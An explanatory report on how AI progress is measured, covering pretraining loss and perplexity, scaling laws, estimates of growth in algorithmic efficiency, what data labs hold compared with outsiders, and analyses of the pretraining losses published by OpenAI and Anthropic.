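# Data for measuring AI progress: lab training records, public benchmarks and the obstacles to sharing

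## What researchers of AI progress need to know, and who holds the data

The study of AI progress is a young field of empirical research into how fast AI systems are improving, whether the pace is changing, and why. There are four main possible explanations. Companies may be putting more computation into training, or their researchers may have found better methods or assembled better data. AI may also be speeding up its own development, since AI systems now write code and run experiments inside the companies that build them. The cause matters because progress that depends on ever larger data centres will last only as long as there is money to build them, whereas progress driven by AI itself could keep accelerating.

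Most of the data needed to measure AI progress belongs to a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known in the field as labs. Knowing roughly how they make a model makes it easier to understand what data they have that outsiders lack.

### How a model is made

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network to give the actual next token a little more probability. OpenAI pretrained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, using a vocabulary of 201,088 different tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

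The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Users then interact with the model through a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which it runs. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

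A lab's training log records the settings of a run, the computation it used, the model's prediction error during training, and often the test scores of intermediate versions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers want to know how capable a model is, but nobody can measure that directly. Logs and benchmarks supply proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for capability.

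### Pretraining loss and perplexity

The most important number in a training log is the pretraining loss, the base model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. Then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

or in words, the mean of −log *p*(next token). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is why the loss also goes by the name of log-perplexity.

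If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their mean, the loss, is 1.386, and the perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.386, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over the gpt-oss vocabulary of 201,088 tokens would have a loss of about 12.2 and a perplexity of 201,088.

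The same number can also be read as a measure of compression. An ideal code needs 1 bit to store a token that the model gives a probability of 0.5, 2 bits for 0.25 and 3 bits for 0.125, so a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in little space. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor. He argues that progress in building better compressors is the key to understanding AI progress in general.

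The loss also depends on the data set and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. In the three-token example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or 1 in 64. If another tokenizer cut the passage into six tokens, and a model again gave the whole a probability of 1 in 64, its loss would be 0.693, half as much, although it predicted the passage no better. Two losses can therefore be compared only on the same text, and only after correcting for how each model divides it.

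### Why outputs do not reveal causes

Data on AI progress cover inputs and outputs. The inputs are computation (for experiments as well as the final training run), staff work, the experiments themselves, data and, now, the labour of AI agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, according to company figures in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). The outputs are loss, benchmark scores and usefulness in real work, which is the hardest to measure.

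A series of outputs, such as model scores, can show that progress has sped up but not why, because different combinations of inputs produce the same curve. Researchers often express progress as growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference date. Efficiency rises when a given level of performance takes less computation to reach. If effective compute grew eightfold in a year, one lab could have got there with four times the computation and twice the efficiency, and another with twice the computation and four times the efficiency. The second lab's research went much better, but nobody could tell that from the models' scores.

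Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability metrics. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improving two to three times as fast as other models. But within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and let models spend more computation on each answer, and the models began to write out their reasoning. The trend dates the acceleration to that period but cannot show how much each change contributed.

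The role of AI assistance is even harder to determine. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic with inside access and tentatively attributes about 80% of the company's current acceleration to help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts this attribution in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts. Anthropic's trend roughly doubled its slope in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived and before coding agents were good enough to contribute. Perhaps Anthropic got its gains from reasoning training later. The two readings partly agree, since METR also thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025, but the public curve is compatible with both.

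OpenAI's pretraining loss is open to the same dispute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes the mundane explanation that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining and then applied two years of human research at once.

A single input figure would often narrow the possible explanations for a result. When Anthropic's model Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether the model had just used an unusual amount of computation. There were no reliable public estimates, so the question stayed open. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Raschka wishes that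 OpenAI's chart of loss by date were also plotted against training FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Readers could then see how much of the fall in loss came from additional computation.

### Where the data are

**Inside the labs.** A lab's own data cover both inputs and outputs, including those of models that no outsider has tried, but they don't cover other labs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions some of Anthropic's data other than training logs: private test suites for AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use the models. Employees can see a lab's data with hardly any delay, while everyone else has to wait until the company decides to release them. OpenAI, for example, published the loss of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, in November 2026. In *Measurements for understanding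 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot see inside AI labs, and gives figures on the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computation. These figures are welcome, but the main problem remains that outsiders see only what a company chooses to show and cannot compare it with the rest. Even METR could not pass on everything it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

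**In open projects.** Some developers publish the code, settings and data of their training runs, so anyone with enough computers can repeat a run and change one thing at a time to separate the causes of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of representative public training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Benchmark scores from finished commercial models could not separate these two effects. However, the study covers only pretraining, its budget is a minute fraction of the compute a leading lab uses for a model, and recipes built from publicly known methods leave out whatever the labs have kept secret. Open projects also lag behind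 the labs by the time a good idea takes to become public, if it ever does.

**Tests of released models** are the source of nearly all public trend lines. Anyone can put questions to a released model and score the answers, and can do so for every company's models on one scale. These tests cover outputs only and start at release, so they miss inputs and unreleased models. Some outside evaluators do get to test models earlier, but companies give this access voluntarily, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). One interviewee thought that testing windows were short and access was restricted because evaluators need to stay on good terms with the companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public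 models.

Researchers can also use indirect evidence. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at the price of computation, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, but can also change for many other reasons.

### The delay between internal use and release

A lab may use a model internally long before outsiders can test it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that labs could develop models in secret and announce them only on release. Later that year, Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months.

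Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* gives a rough measurement of how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones. It uses METR's chart of the company's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The chart dates an internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the true lead would be larger if a small team used it earlier.

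A delay in releasing a model hides more when progress is faster. A three-month delay hides 4 points of progress on an index that rises by 16 points a year, and 8 points if the index rises by 32. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes this argument and expects the delay to grow, because releasing a model takes safeguards, legal work and extra training for general use, which distract a lab from building the next one. Some models may never be released, a worry that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports among staff at both companies.

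A constant delay before release does little harm to trends fitted to release dates, because it shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. A changing delay distorts the slope. If the delay lengthens by three months over a year, the public record for that year shows only nine months of progress, and a real acceleration can look like a steady pace. A shortening delay makes steady progress look like acceleration.

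The delay also hides an input to AI progress, because an unreleased model helps to build its successors while outsiders cannot find out how good it is. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as writing in September 2026 that having the model Astra before its general release had let the team move some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, but outsiders have little better evidence.

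### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two concepts from measurement theory, help in judging any of these metrics. A metric is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

Benchmark scores of small models are noisy, so Patel and Han checked the reliability of their result by training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, to see how much it varied. Surveys can be unreliable and can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and partly because of the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. A larger sample would make the result more repeatable, but it would not fix the framing or correct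 for employees who misjudge how much AI helps them.

Pretraining loss is reliable, since the same base model and tokens give practically the same number every time, at least on a large enough text. Its validity depends on the purpose. It is a very good measure of pretraining but sometimes a very poor measure of what the finished product can do, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

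Benchmarks are run after all the training is done, so they measure such gains, but they are biased in another way. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found an acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The fourth metric showed no acceleration. It came from a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone undetected.

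## What a lab's training records would reveal

Outsiders most need training records to show how fast compute efficiency grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips or staff. This happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The model uses the efficiency of running AI systems, not training them. But the most direct estimate of that efficiency growth is based on the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates from training. The available estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

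A lab can measure efficiency because it knows the loss and computation of every run, while outsiders have to infer it from what companies have made public.

### Loss curves and families of small runs

A loss curve gives the loss at regular intervals during a run, together with the number of tokens processed so far. It shows whether training went smoothly and whether the model was still improving when it stopped. To compare runs of different sizes, researchers use a scaling law. The standard one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla, is

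L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited data. The constants *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. If α were 0.3, doubling the number of parameters would cut A/N^α by 19%.

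Before an expensive run, a lab can train a family of small models with the same recipe, fit a scaling law to their losses and use it to predict the large model's loss. Data from this family would be more useful to an outsider than the large model's loss curve, because it shows how the recipe performs across a range of sizes. Comparing families from different years would then show how much the recipe has improved.

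### How efficiency enters the law

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the computation of a run is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. A better recipe makes a model perform as if it had more parameters or more data than it really has. If efficiency in the use of parameters grows at a yearly rate *g*, and efficiency in the use of data at a rate *h*, then after *t* years

N_eff = N × e^(gt) and D_eff = D × e^(ht)

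These effective quantities take the place of *N* and *D* in the scaling law. Effective compute follows by multiplying them:

C_eff ≈ 6 × N_eff × D_eff = C × e^((g+h)t)

This is the actual computation times the gain in efficiency. Efficiency alone doubles it every ln 2/(*g* + *h*) years.

A lab does not have to assume that efficiency grows at a steady rate. It can divide the computation that the old recipe needs for a given loss by the computation that the new one needs, and call the ratio *G*. If the lab also splits its computation between parameters and data in the best way, the scaling law simplifies to

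L = E + k/(G × C)^γ

where *k* and γ are constants that follow from the others. *G* and *C* appear only as a product, so even someone who knew the loss of a finished model exactly could work out the product and nothing more.

In an invented example, a lab reaches last year's loss with a quarter of the computation, so *G* is 4. It also uses five times as much computation for this year's model, so effective compute rises 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale the two gains add, with efficiency contributing ln 4 = 1.39 and the additional computation ln 5 = 1.61, for a total of 3.00. Efficiency therefore accounts for 1.39/3.00, or about 46%, of the total. An outsider who sees only the final model cannot calculate this split.

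### Ho and colleagues' estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to estimate efficiency growth without a lab's records, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected scores for more than 400 language models, mostly from research papers, on three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). Only about 231 models had all the data the scaling law requires: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They removed about 50 more by keeping at most three models per paper, since near-duplicates would have made the result look more certain than it was. They then fitted around 90 variants of the law with efficiency growth built in, and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit.

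In Ho and colleagues' preferred variant, better methods doubled effective compute every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the variants gave a median of 7.5 months and a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Others usually quote a halving of the required computation about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain per year. Between 2014 and 2023, the trend adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Computation itself grew about a million-fold over the same period, so using more of it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold estimate because they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

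The estimate is now out of date, since its data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and it covers only pretraining. It also does not separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Two years later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho revisited the estimate and described an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill as potentially devastating. The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

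### Gains that depend on scale

Efficiency may not even have a single value, because it can vary with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old recipes at small scale and found that most of the changes they tested help about equally at every size. Together, these changes improved efficiency less than tenfold. Two other changes help more in larger runs. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In their runs, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The other is the correction, introduced with Chinchilla, to how labs divided computation between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results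 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

This undermines the usual reading of the 22,000-fold gain, that researchers kept finding better methods year after year. If they had invented nothing after the transformer and had only trained larger ones, efficiency measured against an LSTM would still have appeared to rise every year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models of one modern design would seem to gain 63% a year against an LSTM and nothing against an ordinary transformer. A growth rate for efficiency therefore means little without a reference recipe and a scale.

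Scale also matters in the invented example, where the lab measured its fourfold efficiency gain at last year's loss. If the new recipe were six times as efficient at this year's larger budget, effective compute would have risen 30-fold, and efficiency would account for 53% of that rise instead of 46%.

Epoch AI points out that the experiments that support scale dependence stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, whereas the conclusions extend to about 10²³. A lab's families of runs could fill much of that gap. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes efficiency estimates at several scales in its list of data that labs could feasibly publish.

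### Later estimates

Later estimates have diverged, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what labs have improved. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far. MIRI calls this catch-up progress because another model may already have reached the same level.

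| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | About 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, rebuilt from known changes | About 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from published models | About 2.8× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training | About 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including later training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

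Matching an existing capability can take much less computation than reaching it first. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, but the 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. A high rate of catch-up therefore does not imply that the leading lab's own methods are improving as fast.

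Fitting such lines also takes more data than the public has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier capability with less computation and for models that did better with the same computation. It required only three models to fit a line. According to Ho, lines through so few points have sometimes produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in one year.

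Some of the disagreement would remain even if labs published their own efficiency figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold per year, counting "compute multipliers" of all sizes that a lab discovers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure may count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and have problems connecting them, which cut utilisation from 60% to 40% of the chips' theoretical speed until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Inside the company this may look like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who estimates computation by assuming the usual 60% utilisation has already counted that gain as computation.

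Multiplying the gains from separate discoveries causes another error. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one by one, the gain was 7.9-fold, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold. A list of multipliers would therefore be a poor substitute for the losses and amounts of computation the lab used to calculate them.

### Computation per run

A full record of computation shows how many chips of each type a run used, for how long, and what fraction of their theoretical speed they reached. Together with the loss, it shows how efficient the training recipe was. Cunningham and colleagues put the training compute of models since 2024 on their list because public estimates of it are scarce and uncertain.

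The amount of computation used in the final training run can be misleading on its own. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, though it was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller base model. In Epoch AI's round-number example of the saving, a company that would earlier have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development still probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, an increase that the size of its final runs would not have shown.

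Labs would also have to agree on what to count. If a large model writes training data for a small one, the small model's total could include or exclude the computation that went into the large one, so two labs with identical practices could report very different figures.

### Reinforcement-learning curves and scores before release

A reinforcement-learning curve shows how a model's success rate on its training tasks rises during training. If the curve also included the computation used by each point, it would show whether more of this training keeps improving performance, and so whether the rapid gains since the first reasoning models were a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend. Labs have published scaling laws for pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues note that those for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

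Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in later training. A year later, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers were able to increase the computation for new reasoning techniques tenfold every four months. At that pace, these techniques would soon have taken up the whole training budget, and their computation could then have grown only as fast as the budget. There is too little public data to tell whether or when this happened.

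Success rates are harder to compare than losses because they depend on the tasks, which a lab can replace at any time. Scoring intermediate models on a fixed benchmark avoids this problem. If a lab tests a model after pretraining and again after each later stage, the differences show how much each stage added to the final score, which can't be worked out from that score alone.

Unreleased models would help show how capability increases with computation. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope from public models equivalent to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in computation. But that slope is based on models from many developers with different methods, and they want it updated with models from after 2024. A lab that has trained models of several sizes with the same recipe could measure the slope directly. Including its unreleased models would also correct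 for selection, since a company has good reason to release the models that turned out well and shelve the others.

### Research compute, staff and AI usage

Labs spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, among other things. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock-market filings and calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of their FLOPs. This required assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining, figures that any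 lab could look up. They also caution that these are shares of money, and that experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual arithmetic because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

How a lab splits its spending affects estimates of what its research yields. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in staff, in computation for experiments and in computation for running AI on research tasks, each weighted by its share of spending. These weights are right only if labs divide their budgets sensibly. In another invented example, a lab doubles its staff in a year, triples its experiments and runs ten times as much AI. If the three take 30%, 60% and 10% of its spending, research effort triples. If they take 20%, 50% and 30%, it quadruples. If efficiency triples in the same year, it has doubled for every doubling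 of effort in the first case, but risen only 1.7-fold in the second. Whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on this ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of spending that goes to running AI on research tasks.

OpenAI published one related number in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But it did not give the starting share. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter yet, whereas growth from 0.5% to 50% would mean that half of its research compute was running coding agents.

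Public data on staffing is a little better. Total staff at leading labs grew by an estimated factor of two to three a year from 2023 to 2025, but the estimates don't separate researchers from salespeople. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Records of who does research, and how senior they are, would easily fix this.

Measuring how much AI contributes is harder. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* bases one estimate on the code OpenAI publishes for Codex. The share of working days on which a contributor merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026. This is a good use of public data, but it covers one product and provides little evidence about research. Labs also survey their own staff, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude sped them up about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues spread that speed-up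 over the 16 index points Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025, which gives about 9% per point. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining at 15% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high but that the effect per point is growing, and they would like a randomised trial to replace the surveys.

### Dates of internal use and failed experiments

A list of when each model became available to staff would let analysts correct the distortions in public trends that arise when the delay before release changes. It would also help them test whether a new model makes the lab's researchers faster, since any speedup in experiments should follow the date the researchers got the model rather than the date the public did. Without such dates, Denain and Wu had to assume that companies paid for the research behind a model one quarter before its release. Separate dates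 for each team would be most useful, because teams that had to wait could serve as a comparison for those that got the model early.

Records of failed experiments would show whether improvements are getting harder to find. A lab might adopt ten improvements in each of two years, but try 50 ideas in the first year and 500 in the second. Its models would show the same progress in both years, even though the second took ten times as many attempts. If AI agents ran most of the additional experiments, the rising total could hide a falling return on each one. The records should also include the size of each test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea can look modest, or even harmful, in a small run and still prove valuable in a large one, so some recorded failures may be ideas that the lab gave up on too early.

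### What complete records would leave open

Even a full set of records would be weak evidence about causes, because labs do not choose experiments at random. They give large runs to ideas that did well in small ones, and probably give more computation to their strongest teams. Projects with more computation will therefore have better results in the records, even where the computation made little difference.

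The inputs also grow together. While staff numbers were rising two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and the use of AI in research has risen at the same time. Suppose that progress depends on staff with a weight *a* and on computation with a weight *b*, so that

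growth in efficiency = a × growth in staff + b × growth in computation

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. If staff and computation both triple every year, the records determine *a* + *b* and nothing else. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 fit exactly as well as 0.2 and 0.8, and ten more years of the same growth would not help. Ho and colleagues met this problem in published models, where better algorithms and larger scale tended to arrive together. It is also one reason why the dispute over how much of Anthropic's speed-up is due to AI has been hard to settle.

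Only independent variation in the inputs can separate them. Some may occur by accident, such as when a data centre opens late and a lab has more researchers than it can supply with chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computation for this purpose, but their results were inconclusive. A lab could also create the variation deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff time and computation, but admit this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both would be cheaper still, although their answers would be opinions about a hypothetical experiment.

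Pretraining loss does not reflect later training, however complete a lab's records are. Records of reinforcement learning do, but they measure success at tasks the lab chose. Even a lab that knew its efficiency gain precisely would need another measure to find out how much more its models could do.

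## The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share this kind of data, and Pachocki concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position. The losses show that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before. Outsiders still dispute the cause because OpenAI did not publish the computation used for each model.

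### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested every base model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on this text and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The differences look small because the scale is logarithmic. The corresponding perplexities are 2.69 for GPT-3.5, 2.48 for GPT-4 and 2.14 for a model with a loss of 0.76. Storing 1,000 tokens of the code would take about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5, 1,310 bits with GPT-4 and 1,100 bits with the model at 0.76, if all three split the code into the same tokens.

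Progress between these values was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. The losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, only GPT-4.5 stands out, a larger model with a loss of about 0.876, a value given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. GPT-5.5 has a similar loss, so OpenAI took more than a year to get back to that level.

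Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. That range includes 0.693, which is exactly one bit per token, or the uncertainty of a coin toss, but there is no known reason why abilities should appear at that point. The link between losses and abilities was also drawn in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.70, at least, was recorded in advance, so it can be proved wrong.

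Pachocki's post also includes two caveats. A chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, does not lower the model's perplexity, so the loss misses much of what OpenAI's models gained in 2024 and 2025. The amount of held-out text is also small.

### METR's two-segment fit

To measure the change of pace, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR described the losses with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. A fit of this kind has the form

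L(t) = a − b × t − c × max(0, t − τ)

Here *t* is the release date in years, *a* is the loss at the start and *b* is the yearly fall in loss before the breakpoint τ. The last term is zero until τ, and afterwards it makes the loss fall by an additional *c* per year. The usual way to fit the line is to try different dates for τ, find the *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of squared distances between the line and the data for each date, and choose the date with the smallest sum.

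For OpenAI's models, the breakpoint falls in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. METR's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which the three researchers did not use in the fit.

The factor of 7.1 is imprecise. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The line has four parameters fitted to at most 13 points, and its steep part covers only nine months. A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, so the better fit alone is weak evidence of a real break. In its study of capability metrics, Epoch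 AI therefore accepted a break only if the improvement in fit outweighed a statistical penalty for the extra parameters. It also checked how well each curve predicted later models.

The first segment also averages two very different periods. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08 in at most a year, which is at least half the pace of 2026. It then hardly moved for almost three years. The recent fall is extraordinary compared with this plateau, but much less so compared with the earlier decline.

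The size and timing of the speed-up also depend on whether GPT-4.5 is treated as an exception or as part of the trend. If we count only OpenAI's best loss so far, it fell by roughly 0.018 a year from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). It then fell from 0.876 to 0.76 in at most 21 months, or by about 0.066 a year. The pace still rises, but perhaps fourfold instead of sevenfold, and the change begins a year earlier.

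### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Under a standard scaling law, loss should fall more slowly as models improve. The law in its simplified form is L = E + k/(G × C)^γ, where *E* is the irreducible loss and *G* × *C* is effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate *r*, the part of the loss above *E* shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and so

yearly fall in loss ≈ γ × r × (L − E)

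As the loss approaches *E*, less removable loss remains, so steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss more slowly. If *E* is 0.50 for OpenAI's code, a value used only for illustration, a model at 0.90 has 0.40 of removable loss and a model at 0.80 has 0.30. With steady growth in effective compute, the yearly fall in loss should then be a quarter smaller at 0.80 than at 0.90. For the fall to become 7.1 times as steep instead, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen by a factor of 7.1 × 0.40/0.30, or about 9.5.

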